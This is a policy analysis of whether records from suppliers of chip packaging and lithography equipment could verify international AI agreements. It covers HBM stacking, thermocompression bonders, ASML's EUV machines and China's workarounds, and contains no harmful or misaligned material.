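# Tracking the suppliers of chip packaging equipment to verify AI agreements

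## How AI accelerators are packaged and what supplier tracking would check

An AI accelerator is a packaged computer chip built to train or run AI models. Examples include Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. Developers use thousands of accelerators together to build the most capable models, so several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit AI by capping or monitoring these chips. Such agreements need verification, a way for each government to check that the others are following the rules. Part of verification is finding out how many accelerators the world's factories are making, including any that a government makes in secret.

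Inspectors could estimate how many AI accelerators a country has from the finished chips or from the machines that make them. Chipmaking machines are expensive, few firms build them, and those firms know where they delivered them. Most writing on the subject concerns lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. But accelerators also go through a later stage called packaging, in which a manufacturer joins separate pieces of silicon into one device. Packaging requires its own machines and materials, and their suppliers' records could be evidence of how many accelerators a country can produce.

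### From wafer to finished package

Chipmakers produce circuits on silicon wafers and then cut each wafer into pieces called dies. Epoch AI, a research organisation, explains in a 2026 report on Huawei's chips that an accelerator's two core components are logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stores data and feeds it to the logic dies. A single logic die can be only about 850 square millimetres in area, so designers put several side by side. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator combines two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM.

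Each of those stacks starts as wafers of DRAM, the common working memory of computers. For HBM, the memory maker has to add vertical connections. A plasma etcher cuts holes into the silicon, a few micrometres wide and some tens of micrometres deep. Deposition tools line the holes with an insulator and a thin film of metal, a plating tool fills them with copper, and a polisher removes the excess. These copper-filled holes are called through-silicon vias (TSVs), and at this point they extend only partway through the wafer.

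Thinning the wafer exposes the other end of the vertical connections that run through it. A standard wafer is about three quarters of a millimetre thick, which is too thick to stack by the dozen. The memory maker uses a temporary bonder and a special adhesive to glue the wafer face down to a rigid carrier, and a grinder removes the back until only tens of micrometres remain. Without the carrier, a wafer that thin would curl or crack. The maker then puts contacts on the newly exposed side, releases the wafer from its carrier and cuts it into dies.

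A thermocompression (TC) bonder then builds the stack. It picks up a thinned die, aligns it with the one below, and presses and heats the pair to join the tiny solder bumps between them. The base die at the bottom handles traffic in and out of the stack. Some makers lay an insulating film between the dies before bonding, while SK Hynix of South Korea melts the solder of a whole stack in one heating step and then fills the gaps with a moulding compound. For taller stacks, manufacturers are developing hybrid bonding, which joins copper directly to copper without solder. Stacking errors compound with each added die. If each die went on correctly 99 times in 100, only about 89 of every 100 twelve-die stacks would work.

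The logic dies come from a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs. For leading accelerators, the foundry is usually TSMC in Taiwan. An interposer, a wiring layer with thousands of fine connections, links the logic dies to the memory. Epoch AI describes it as usually a passive silicon die with dense copper routing. TSMC calls its family of processes CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate", which is the order of assembly. In the basic version, TSMC prints the wiring on a silicon wafer, mounts the logic dies and finished HBM stacks on it with a die bonder, fills the space beneath them with resin, and cuts the wafer into separate assemblies. For Blackwell, it uses a variant that replaces the continuous sheet of silicon with small silicon bridges set into a moulded layer.

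The package substrate connects this delicate assembly to an ordinary circuit board, whose contacts are much coarser. Substrate makers build it from alternating layers of copper wiring and insulation, usually Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF), a resin film from the Japanese company Ajinomoto. TSMC or a contract packaging firm (known as an OSAT) solders the assembly onto the substrate, fits a lid or stiffener, and tests the finished accelerator.

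### What an inspector would need to know

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two jobs. Inspectors must confirm that declared uses of computing power follow the rules, and that there are no large undeclared uses, which includes ruling out hidden data centres and hidden collections of chips. The paper proposes six "layers", each a largely independent source of assurance: security features on the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Toolmakers' records are not one of the six, but they are relevant to the search for hidden chips because the capacity to build accelerators limits how many could be hidden.

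Records of bonder sales could help track new chips, but not find those that already exist. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that if every new accelerator goes into a monitored facility, governments have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. That first search would be hard. According to figures the paper cites, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company, and hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner.

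For production after that date, an inspector has to establish what the declared packaging plants can make, whether other plants or machines exist, and whether any machine has gone somewhere other than its stated destination. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) works through similar possibilities for chip factories, or fabs. A declared fab might make more chips than it reports, so Baker suggests watching its purchases of materials and keeping permanent monitors at its gates. A declared fab might also house undeclared machines, so inspectors would look for them on site and check for machines or components coming in. Inspectors can't monitor the gates of an undeclared fab, so evidence has to come from somewhere else. A foreign toolmaker's files are one of the few places outside the suspected country's control where that evidence might exist.

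The simplest of those files is the sales ledger. Suppose the makers of a certain bonder have delivered 400 machines to a country, and its government declares 370 and documents the scrapping of 20. An inspector can tell without visiting a plant that ten are missing. Serial numbers let the inspector trace a machine on the factory floor back to its sale, and they prevent an owner from showing the same machine at two sites. Installation records give a machine's location until the owner moves or resells it. Orders for spare parts are weaker evidence of location but better evidence of use. If a plant keeps buying wear parts for a machine it reported as scrapped, the machine may still be running.

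Auditors would need to test such records, and could model their checks on proposals for auditing chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends tracing a random sample of exported chips through contracts, bills of lading, shipping manifests and the receiving facility's intake records. The paper recommends sampling because following every chip through distributors and resellers in several jurisdictions would not be feasible. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also favours random audits, because a frontier training run needs so many chips that a sample would probably catch some of the diverted ones.

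That reasoning does not apply well to bonders. Someone diverting chips has to divert thousands, but a modest number of bonders, run for a few years, could stack the memory for a great many accelerators, and a small sample could easily miss those machines. Because there are far fewer bonders than chips, auditors could reasonably try to trace all of them.

### What the published proposals provide

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains the fullest treaty text, for an agreement led by the United States and China. Under Article VI, a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the monitoring of chip plants and key inputs to production. Monitoring would begin with fabrication and cover the fabrication of HBM and logic chips, testing, packaging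 and assembly. If the body could not track a plant, production there would have to stop.

The article treats equipment more strictly than chips. Transfers of AI chips between member states have a presumption of approval, but each transfer of the equipment for making them needs a consensus of the Executive Council, on which the United States and China would hold the first two seats. Scher and colleagues justify the difference on the grounds that accelerators are typically used for a few years, while a production line can keep making them for many. They worry in particular about a country that joins, builds up a supply chain while in good standing, and then leaves.

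Article II defines the equipment as anything used to fabricate, test, assemble or package AI chips, and includes "advanced-packaging equipment" among its examples. Neither article names a bonder, and the complete list would go in an annex that someone still has to write. That annex would matter a great deal because, read literally, the definition covers every grinder and dicing saw at any plant that packages AI chips, including general-purpose machines that the industry uses on all sorts of products. ABF is a material, so it falls outside the definition of equipment, although it might count as a key input.

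*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes an international register of critical items in three tiers, the third of which covers advanced packaging. That tier names hybrid bonding machines, both for joining whole wafers and for placing single dies on a wafer, along with equipment for producing HBM and for packaging processes such as CoWoS. It does not name thermocompression (TC) bonders. They would presumably count as HBM equipment, but the omission is odd, since TC bonders have built most of the HBM in existence and hybrid bonding is only starting to enter memory production. Firms would have to declare transfers of registered items, customs authorities would help catch diversions, and auditors would follow tagged parts through the supply chain. The paper cites American disclosure rules on tin, tungsten, tantalum and gold from conflict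 zones as a precedent.

Elsewhere the usual example is lithography. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) illustrates its call for controls on critical equipment and materials with silicon wafers and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML makes. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart also use EUV machines as an example. They think tracking such components could probably prevent covert chip production for years, provided no alternative way of making chips becomes viable. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) includes packaging as a step in a continuous chain of custody, which follows each wafer from the fab through dicing and packaging and ends with the chip's final owner in a directory. Governments would learn about new fabs by monitoring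 the supply of lithography equipment.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that six include tracking of chip production, but only two, the draft agreement and the register, include export controls on fab equipment. They consider it feasible today to monitor every new chip because so few plants need watching. TSMC dominates CoWoS packaging, with no rival at comparable scale or yield, and only three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the HBM. They expect covert fabs to become more practical as the computing power needed for a violation falls, and say that tracking fab equipment would then strengthen control over fabs.

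They are confident that nobody can run a covert fab at present because a modern fab is so large and complex. That reasoning applies only partly to packaging, since a packaging line is generally smaller and simpler than a leading-edge fab. A government that had secretly set aside logic dies and memory might find packaging the easiest stage to conceal. Watching the known packaging plants would not reveal a hidden line, but a few unexplained gaps in a list of bonders might.

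### Four questions about each machine or material

A packaging item is more worth tracking if few firms supply it, it is specific to accelerators, counts of it closely follow accelerator output, and it is hard to replace.

How many companies and governments have to cooperate depends on the number of suppliers. If one firm sells nearly all the machines of a type, its sales records cover nearly all of those machines worldwide. If ten suppliers in five countries sell them, a worldwide count is only as reliable as the records that the least cooperative supplier provides.

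Equipment is specific if tracking it would raise few false alarms. A new machine for stacking HBM is a fairly clear sign of accelerator production, because almost all HBM ends up in accelerators and similar high-performance chips. Scher and colleagues similarly expect inspectors to recognise the chips themselves partly by their large HBM capacity. Grinders are much less specific, because manufacturers also thin wafers for phones, cars and memory cards. An inspector who learned of a hundred new grinders would not know whether they were meant for accelerators.

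How closely a count follows output is partly a matter of arithmetic. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that inspectors could put an upper bound on a fab's production from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. The equivalent for a bonder would be:

accelerators per year ≤ (machines × dies placed per hour × hours run × yield) ÷ dies placed per accelerator

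Yield here is the share of dies that end up in working products. A sales ledger gives only the number of machines. The other terms come from engineering knowledge or inspection, and they change. An accelerator with eight stacks of twelve memory dies needs 96 placements, and one with eight stacks of sixteen needs 128, so the same bonders would stack memory for a quarter fewer accelerators. Interposers are changing faster. According to Epoch AI, TSMC plans to increase package size between 2026 and 2028 from 5.5 to 14 times the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. A line producing a constant area of interposer would make fewer than half as many of the largest packages in 2028 as in 2026.

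A count of packages is also a poor measure of computing power, which is what an agreement would limit. Epoch AI's median estimates for 2026 are 1.5 million accelerators for Huawei and 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's total is about a quarter of Nvidia's, but its accelerators together provide less than 4% as much computing power. An inspector needs to know which accelerators a plant makes as well as how many.

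The consequences for the inspector depend on how a manufacturer replaces a supplier. Switching to another foreign supplier is the mildest case, because records still exist and the parties can bring the new supplier into the agreement. If the manufacturer instead buys a domestic copy of the equipment, the sales records belong to a company under the authority of the government the inspector is checking. American export controls, which have covered HBM itself since December 2024, give Chinese firms a strong reason to develop such copies.

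The manufacturer might also change the process so that it no longer needs the machine. The foreign supplier's records would still be accurate, but they would no longer indicate the manufacturer's output. Huawei may already have done something like this. Epoch AI estimates that half of Huawei's 1.5 million accelerators for 2026 are of a type called the 950PR, which probably uses slower memory instead of HBM stacks. Another 430,000 would use foreign HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in earlier, and 80,000 would use newly smuggled HBM. That leaves about 240,000 with HBM made in China. Epoch AI acknowledges that this mix is uncertain, but if it is roughly right, even a perfect count of the memory-stacking machines in China would be relevant to only about one in six of the accelerators Huawei makes this year. The 950PR still appears to have two logic dies in one package, so the machines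 that join dies side by side would probably have handled most of the others.

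## Lithography machines as the model for tracking equipment

Making an accelerator's logic dies requires a lithography machine, whatever memory the accelerator uses. The machine projects the pattern of one circuit layer onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating, and the chipmaker develops and etches that pattern before printing the next layer. Finer patterns need light of a shorter wavelength. Immersion machines, the most advanced kind of deep ultraviolet (DUV) equipment, use 193-nanometre light and sharpen the image with a film of water between the lens and the wafer. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light and can print in one exposure patterns that would take an immersion machine several. Chipmakers name their processes after sizes such as 7 nm or 3 nm. These numbers no longer measure any particular feature, but a smaller number still means denser transistors.

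### Why EUV machines are easy to track

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because the chip supply chain is narrow. EUV lithography is probably its narrowest point. ASML is the only manufacturer (International Business Times, *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030*, 2026). It shipped 44 of its standard EUV model in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026). In its second-quarter results, ASML (2026) put its capacity at about 65 for 2026, with 30% more planned for 2027. An auditor could follow up every machine at these volumes.

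The machines are also hard to hide. Each is about the size of a bus and arrives in parts, which ASML's engineers assemble in the customer's cleanroom. Afterwards the owner relies on ASML for spare parts, repairs and upgrades. Service and upgrades brought in €3.29 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than a quarter of ASML's revenue. That figure covers every type of machine ASML sells, so we can't use it to estimate how long an EUV machine would keep running if ASML withdrew its engineers. But it suggests that ASML stays in contact with its customers long after a sale, and an inspector could use the resulting records to check whether a machine is still where ASML installed it.

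### From machine throughput to wafers

ASML publishes how fast its machines work, so a count of them puts a ceiling on production:

wafers per month ≤ (machines × exposures per hour × hours run per month) ÷ EUV exposures per finished wafer

The current model, the NXE:3800E, processes 230 wafers an hour, according to Tom's Hardware. Each of these is a single pass through the machine, and a finished wafer needs many passes because several of its layers require EUV. In a 30-day month of 720 hours, one machine could make at most 165,600 exposures. Suppose, for illustration, that a process uses 20 EUV exposures per wafer and the machine is exposing wafers 80% of the time. One machine could then support about 6,600 finished wafers a month, and ten could support 66,000. An inspector who wanted a strict upper limit would assume no stoppages, which raises the figure to 8,280 per machine.

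The result depends heavily on the number of exposures per wafer. With 25 exposures instead of 20, it falls from 6,600 to 5,300. An inspector would need the number of exposures from the chipmaker, or from engineers who had studied its chips. The published speed also assumes a certain dose of light, and layers that need more light take longer.

Upgrades increase production capacity without adding machines. ASML plans to introduce a model in early 2027 that handles 260 wafers an hour, and it sells upgrade packages that make existing machines faster. At 260 wafers an hour, each machine could make 21,600 more exposures a month. A ledger would therefore have to record each machine's upgrades as well as its serial number and address.

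The formula also leaves out everything that happens to a wafer outside the EUV machine. A fab may have too few etching tools to keep up, or lose much of its output to defects. The formula does not distinguish between accelerators, phone processors and memory chips either.

### Immersion machines and SMIC's 7 nm-class chips

Export restrictions bar Chinese chipmakers from buying EUV machines, so an inspector who applied the formula to China and assumed the restrictions had worked would get a ceiling of zero. Yet SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes 7 nm-class chips in volume. According to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026), it is the only domestic source of such chips for Huawei's Ascend accelerators and those of its rival Cambricon.

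SMIC does this with immersion machines and a technique called multipatterning. A chipmaker splits a pattern that is too dense for one exposure into two or more sparser ones and prints them one after another, slightly offset. It can also print a coarse pattern, deposit a thin film along the edges of the lines, and use that film as a template for lines twice as dense. Both methods add steps, and each step can cause misalignment or defects. Epoch AI says that pushing DUV further would lower throughput and raise costs. It puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips.

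Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, identify the NXT:1980, an older ASML immersion machine, as fully capable of making 7 nm-class logic. They think it could probably go beyond 7 nm if someone were willing to ignore or subsidise the poor throughput and yield. A government building accelerators in breach of a treaty might well be willing to do so. When they wrote, in September 2025, ASML could still sell this machine to China, including to certain SMIC plants.

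Estimates of SMIC's output at 7 nm and below are uncertain. Patel and colleagues forecast a capacity of 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and call these figures conservative. SMIC's published results are a weak check on them. The Standard's *Chinese chipmaker SMIC increases prices on strong AI demand* (2026) reports a total monthly capacity equivalent to 1.1 million 8-inch wafers. The 60,000 wafers forecast for 2026 are 12-inch wafers, which have 2.25 times the area, so they would make up about an eighth of that total. SMIC added 8,000 12-inch wafers of monthly capacity in the second quarter. That pace fits the forecast, but the added capacity could equally be for older processes.

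Revenue is no better a guide to accelerator output. SMIC's co-chief executive attributed the second quarter's growth in shipments mainly to AI-related demand for chips other than CPUs and GPUs. The same seems to be true of the third quarter. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that demand for power-management, specialty memory and controller chips grew faster than SMIC expected.

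It is also unclear how far 7 nm capacity limits the number of accelerators China can make. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes this capacity as a more immediate constraint on China's attempt to replace Nvidia than its ability to design chips. Epoch AI and Patel and colleagues think the shortage of HBM limits Huawei more than SMIC's capacity does. Both views may be right, since Huawei could have enough logic dies while smaller designers wait for theirs. If HBM is the tighter limit for Huawei, an estimate based on even an exact count of SMIC's lithography machines would overstate how many accelerators Huawei can finish.

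An inspector could also try to count immersion machines, but there are many more of them, and few would be needed to make accelerator dies. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a 7 nm-class wafer takes 40 immersion exposures and that an older machine averages 200 exposures an hour, including stoppages. One machine could then support 3,600 wafers a month, and 17 could support the 60,000 in the forecast for SMIC. Even if the real requirement were three times as high, it would be close to the 45 immersion machines ASML sold worldwide in the third quarter of 2026. Chinese fabs use the same kind of machine for much less advanced chips, so a few dozen making accelerator dies would not stand out in a national total.

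Some of the machines delivered to China may not be in use yet. Patel and colleagues say that Chinese firms order years' worth of equipment before new controls take effect. ASML explains its surge in Chinese sales differently. Heise online's *Lithography systems* reports the company's explanation that it had "underserved" the market before 2022 and built up a backlog of orders. Installation records would help an inspector separate working machines from those in storage. ASML should still be able to provide them, because it expects China to account for about 20% of its revenue in 2026. The MATCH Act, a bill American lawmakers are considering, could reduce that business and ASML's knowledge of the machines.

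A count of the machines at SMIC would miss two other sources of logic dies. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls, according to Patel and colleagues, and the machines that printed those dies were in Taiwan. Patel and colleagues also believe that Huawei owns and operates several new fabs through affiliated companies, and they cite reports that the fabs' combined output could exceed SMIC's in 2026. In August 2026, The Standard still described SMIC as the only Chinese foundry able to mass-produce 7 nm logic chips. That makes the reports of such high output look premature, although a plant that Huawei ran for its own use might not count as a foundry.

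### China's own lithography machines

A sales ledger is less useful once a country can build the machines itself, and China may be near that point for immersion lithography. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, reports that production of domestic machines has begun and that the programme is moving towards limited commercial use. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, draws on Financial Times reporting to say that Huawei is funding Chinese lithography suppliers and pressing SMIC to adopt their tools. The most prominent of these machines uses lenses from the German firm Zeiss, which sells them only to ASML, so the lenses presumably came from ASML machines or spare parts. If so, the supply of lenses may limit how many copies can be built, and an inspector would then want records of lenses and scrapped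 machines as well as new sales.

EUV is much further off. Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October 2026 that China is developing its own EUV machine but gave no date, according to the Russian-language report *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). Around the same time, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex exhibited a prototype EUV light source, without switching it on. Its claimed output is just over 15 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. Early machines in ASML's NXE:3400 series had sources of 125 to 150 watts, which was too little for high-volume production. The real gap is probably wider, because Langdao seems to have measured the light where it originates, while ASML measures what remains after a mirror has collected and focused it. Langdao expects to take three to five years to commercialise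 the source, and a complete machine also requires extremely precise mirrors and moving stages.

Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University suspects that China's announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States and its allies that export restrictions are futile. He says China claimed to have a DUV machine several years ago, but he has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. Epoch AI thinks that China probably won't have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. If these assessments are right, a treaty signed in the next few years could rely on ASML's EUV records for some time. However, outsiders can judge only what Chinese firms have chosen to reveal, and a secret programme could be further along.

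### How lithography answers the four questions

| | EUV machines | Immersion machines |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies them? | ASML alone | ASML, Nikon of Japan and, on a small scale, Chinese firms |
| Are they specific to accelerators? | No. They also print phone and computer processors and memory | No. They also print many kinds of less advanced chip |
| Does a count follow accelerator output? | It gives a ceiling on wafers, if exposures per wafer and upgrades are known | Poorly. A small part of the fleet could print all the accelerator dies |
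| How easily can a chipmaker replace them? | No rival supplier, and a Chinese copy is years away, but multipatterning can substitute at 7 nm and somewhat below | Chinese copies are entering production, apparently with some foreign parts |

EUV scores almost perfectly on the first question and much less well on the others. ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, which guarantees a complete list of them, but SMIC found a way to make accelerator dies without them. The number of suppliers is therefore a poor guide to how easily a machine can be replaced, and a packaging machine with three or four makers could be harder to do without than one with a single maker.

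Packaging equipment could also be more specific to AI chips than lithography machines are. Memory companies accounted for 46% of ASML's equipment revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and much of what they make is ordinary memory for phones and computers. A machine that stacks HBM has far fewer uses. It would also be relevant to any accelerator with HBM made in China, whether the logic dies came from SMIC's immersion machines, a hidden Huawei fab or a stockpile of TSMC dies.

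## Thermocompression bonders that stack memory

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron all use thermocompression (TC) bonders to stack thinned memory dies into HBM. Each bonder costs about $2 million, far less than a lithography machine, and several firms sell them. It is unclear how much a list of a company's bonders would help in estimating how many stacks it can make.

### One bonding cycle

Each die arrives at the bonder with a grid of solder-tipped copper pillars on one face and matching copper pads on the other. *Machine-learning based methodologies for 3d x-ray measurement, characterization and optimization* (2021) describes a laboratory stack with dies 50 micrometres thick and solder bumps 20 micrometres wide, spaced 40 micrometres apart from centre to centre. At that spacing, placing a die 20 micrometres out of position would put every bump halfway to the wrong pad, and a much smaller error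 could weaken the joints.

A vacuum tool first picks a die from the diced wafer and passes it to the bonding head. Cameras locate marks on the die and on the one below, and the machine shifts the head until the marks line up. The head lowers the die until the bumps touch the pads, and presses while a heater raises the temperature. Tin-silver solder melts at a little over 220°C. Once it has melted and wetted the pads, the head cools while still holding the die in place. If the head let go too early, the thin die could spring out of shape and pull the soft joints apart.

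The bonder repeats the cycle for each die, 8 to 12 times per stack, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Supplied to SK Hynix HBM Lines*. Heating and cooling take time, so manufacturers fit several heads to one machine. Faults are hard to find afterwards because the joints are buried. The laboratory team used X-ray microscopy to look for empty pockets, misaligned bumps and solder that had not stuck.

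### Bonding through a film, or melting the whole stack at once

Lin (2024) reports that Samsung and Micron put an insulating film between the dies. In this process, called thermocompression with non-conductive film (TC-NCF), the manufacturer laminates the film over the bumps before cutting the wafer, so each die comes with a piece of film attached. When the bonder heats and presses the die, the film softens and flows aside, the solder melts against the pads, and the film then hardens around the joints.

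In the film process, the bonder has to press hard enough to push the film out from under thousands of bumps, but evenly enough not to crack the die, and it has to hold each die until the joint has formed. Adding bumps helps carry heat out of the stack, but more bumps need more force, which limits how many a designer can add. *The TC Bonder Drama* (Wang, 2025) cites a report that Micron's version of the process makes its bonders more expensive.

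SK Hynix used film up to HBM2, the second generation. The company says later products needed thinner dies, which could warp under the heat and pressure. It switched to mass reflow with moulded underfill (MR-MUF). The bonder still places the dies one by one, but it only has to tack them in place. An oven then melts the solder, and the moulding compound goes in.

MR-MUF moves part of the work from the bonder to the oven and the moulding equipment. The bonder needs less force but must still place each die accurately and keep it flat. The process also needs an even coat of flux, a chemical that strips oxide from the metal so that the solder sticks. Flux matters enough commercially that Hanwha Semitech, a South Korean bonder maker, is suing its rival Hanmi Semiconductor over three patents on inspecting and levelling it, according to *한미반도체 VS 한화세미텍, TC본더 특허분쟁 조정 돌입…재판 연기* (권, 2026).

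The choice of process affects how many stacks a bonder can help make. TheElec reports that Samsung once tried mass reflow on stacked memory for servers and found that throughput was much higher than with the film process. But the memory's physical properties got worse, and Samsung concluded that the method would not suit its HBM. The test involved a different product, so it doesn't show how much faster SK Hynix's HBM lines are than Samsung's. Still, an inspector who used the same figure for dies per hour at both companies would probably be wrong about at least one.

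The sales record may not show which process a customer uses. Hanmi has the technology for both processes, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Secures 71% Global Market Share in TC Bonders This Year* (2025). An inspector would need to know the machine's exact configuration or see the equipment around it. A reflow oven and a moulding press next to the bonders would suggest MR-MUF.

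### Who makes the bonders

The best public figures on the market come from TechInsights, a research firm, but Hanmi published them. Hanmi announced in December 2025 that, according to TechInsights, it had earned $247.7 million from HBM bonders in the first three quarters of the year, or 71.2% of the market's revenue. That implies a total market of about $348 million over those nine months.

| Supplier | Home country | Memory makers it supplies | Share of HBM bonder revenue, January to September 2025 |
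|---|---|---|---|
| Hanmi Semiconductor | South Korea | SK Hynix, Micron and Chinese firms | 71.2% |
| SEMES | South Korea | Samsung, its parent company | 13.1% |
| ASMPT | Singapore | SK Hynix; Samsung is evaluating its machines | 5.6% |
| Yamaha Robotics, which includes the former Shinkawa | Japan | Not named in the announcement | 5.6% |
| Hanwha Semitech | South Korea | SK Hynix | No separate figure; at most 4.5% |
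| Kulicke and Soffa | Singapore and United States | Offering its machines to memory makers | No separate figure; at most 4.5% |
| Besi | Netherlands | Better known for hybrid bonders | No separate figure; at most 4.5% |

The four named shares add up to 95.5%, which leaves 4.5%, or about $16 million, for everyone else. At the exchange rate in Hanmi's announcement, that is only about 23 billion won, but Hanwha Semitech's TC bonder alone brought in more than 90 billion won in 2025, according to The Korea Herald's *Hanwha Semitech unveils 2nd-generation hybrid bonder* (2026). For both figures to be right, Hanwha would have had to book roughly three quarters of its sales in the last three months of the year. This is possible, since the company returned to profit in that quarter. TechInsights may also have counted the sales differently or missed some. An inspector would need the suppliers' own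 delivery records to find out.

TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor Reportedly Sees Strong TC Bonder Demand from Micron, Chinese Clients* (2025) repeats a higher figure for Hanmi, from the newspaper Chosun Daily, which claimed that the company held 90% of the market for HBM3E bonders. The 90% figure covers one generation of memory, whereas the 71.2% covers bonders for all HBM. It also dates from April 2025, when Samsung was redesigning its HBM3E because of poor yields and Hanwha had only just won its first order, so a count restricted to HBM3E would have given SEMES and Hanwha very little weight. The 90% is the weaker figure because the article does not specify whether it refers to revenue or machines, but the two figures don't necessarily conflict.

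Kulicke and Soffa may begin supplying memory makers. In *Introducing New Solutions to Address Emerging Assembly Challenges* (2026), the company says that customers already use its APTURA bonders to assemble advanced logic chips and that it now offers them for high-performance memory. It is expanding production and expects its TC bonding business to grow by about 70% in its 2026 financial year. If memory makers start buying these bonders, a register limited to today's suppliers of HBM bonders would soon be out of date.

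An inspector would need records from at least five companies, compared with one for EUV lithography. However, Hanmi and SEMES, both South Korean, took 84% of the revenue in TechInsights' figures, and Hanwha is also South Korean. The South Korean government could therefore supply, or withhold, most of these records. Samsung owns SEMES, so SEMES's records would be less independent when inspectors wanted to check Samsung.

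### How SK Hynix went from one supplier to three

For years, SK Hynix bought its HBM bonders only from Hanmi, an arrangement Wang dates to 2017. Between the second half of 2023 and June 2024, SK Hynix ordered 358.7 billion won of equipment from Hanmi, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor, Steady Orders for HBM TC Bonder*. At roughly the current price of 3 billion won per machine, that would buy about 120 bonders.

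ASMPT became a supplier to SK Hynix in late 2024 with an order for dozens of machines to make twelve-die HBM3E, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Places HBM4 TC Bonder Order With ASMPT* (2025). Hanwha Semitech won its first contract in March 2025. Hanmi objected that Hanwha was infringing its patents. It also raised its prices to SK Hynix by 25–28%, began charging for maintenance that had been free, and withdrew engineers from SK Hynix's plant.

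These measures did not reverse the change. In 2025 SK Hynix placed orders worth 80.5 billion won with Hanwha and 55.2 billion won with Hanmi, according to the Korean-language article *한미반도체, SK하이닉스에 96억원 규모 TC 본더 공급* (박, 2026). By December 2025 SK Hynix was using about 50 bonders to make HBM4, and TrendForce's sources said roughly half came from ASMPT.

Hanwha's experience was less encouraging for a would-be supplier. It began developing a TC bonder in 2020 and took about five years to win a contract from SK Hynix. In December 2025, nine months after the contract was signed, TrendForce's sources said that SK Hynix was not using Hanwha's machines on its newest production line, for HBM4. The machines may have been making HBM3E, the product Hanwha's first order was meant for.

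Samsung is going through a similar process with ASMPT. The two companies finished early tests with a demonstration machine in the first quarter of 2026 and then agreed to evaluate a machine on a working production line, according to ZDNet Korea's *삼성전자, ASMPT와 HBM TC본더 평가...공급망 다변화 지속*. Samsung could still choose not to buy if the machine performs poorly or the companies can't agree on a price. ASMPT already sells to SK Hynix, but Samsung is still doing its own testing, partly because it uses film and SK Hynix does not.

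A memory maker can thus switch to an established foreign supplier within a year or two, while a new supplier needs much longer to develop a machine. Switching to an established supplier would not weaken verification much if the agreement covered all of them from the start. If it covered only Hanmi, because Hanmi had 71% of the market, then by the end of 2025 an inspector would have missed about half of the bonders on SK Hynix's HBM4 lines.

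SK Hynix also kept buying from Hanmi, placing orders in January and June 2026. By October it had given Hanmi a plaque of appreciation for its technical help. The patent dispute has gone to mediation. SK Hynix added suppliers without replacing Hanmi, which suggests that Hanmi's machines were still worth having despite the higher price and the quarrel.

Press reports conflict on whose machines SK Hynix used to make twelve-die HBM3E. According to the January 2026 article on Hanmi's order, SK Hynix used only Hanmi's machines until the middle of 2025, but TrendForce says that ASMPT's machines helped it start mass production. ASMPT's installation records would settle the matter, which outsiders can't easily do.

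### How many bonders the industry buys each year

South Korean companies disclose large contracts in regulatory filings, which give the customer, the value and the delivery date. In June 2026, Hanmi announced a sale to SK Hynix worth 44.2 billion won, or $28.7 million. The Korea Herald's *SK hynix orders new equipment worth 44.2 bln won for next-gen HBM4* divides this by a typical price of 3 billion won to get about 15 machines. The same method gives about three machines for the January order of 9.65 billion won.

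These counts depend on the assumed price per machine. SK Hynix paid ASMPT about 4 billion won each for seven machines ordered in November 2025. At that price, the June order from Hanmi would have covered 11 bonders instead of 15.

Sales figures give a rough count of the machines sold across the industry. At the exchange rate in Hanmi's announcement, the $348 million market of early 2025 was worth about 514 billion won, enough for about 170 machines at 3 billion won each or 130 at 4 billion. If sales had continued at the same pace, the annual total would have been between 170 and 230 machines. Sales probably slowed, because Hanmi's total revenue in the fourth quarter was half that of the third, according to Digital Today (2026).

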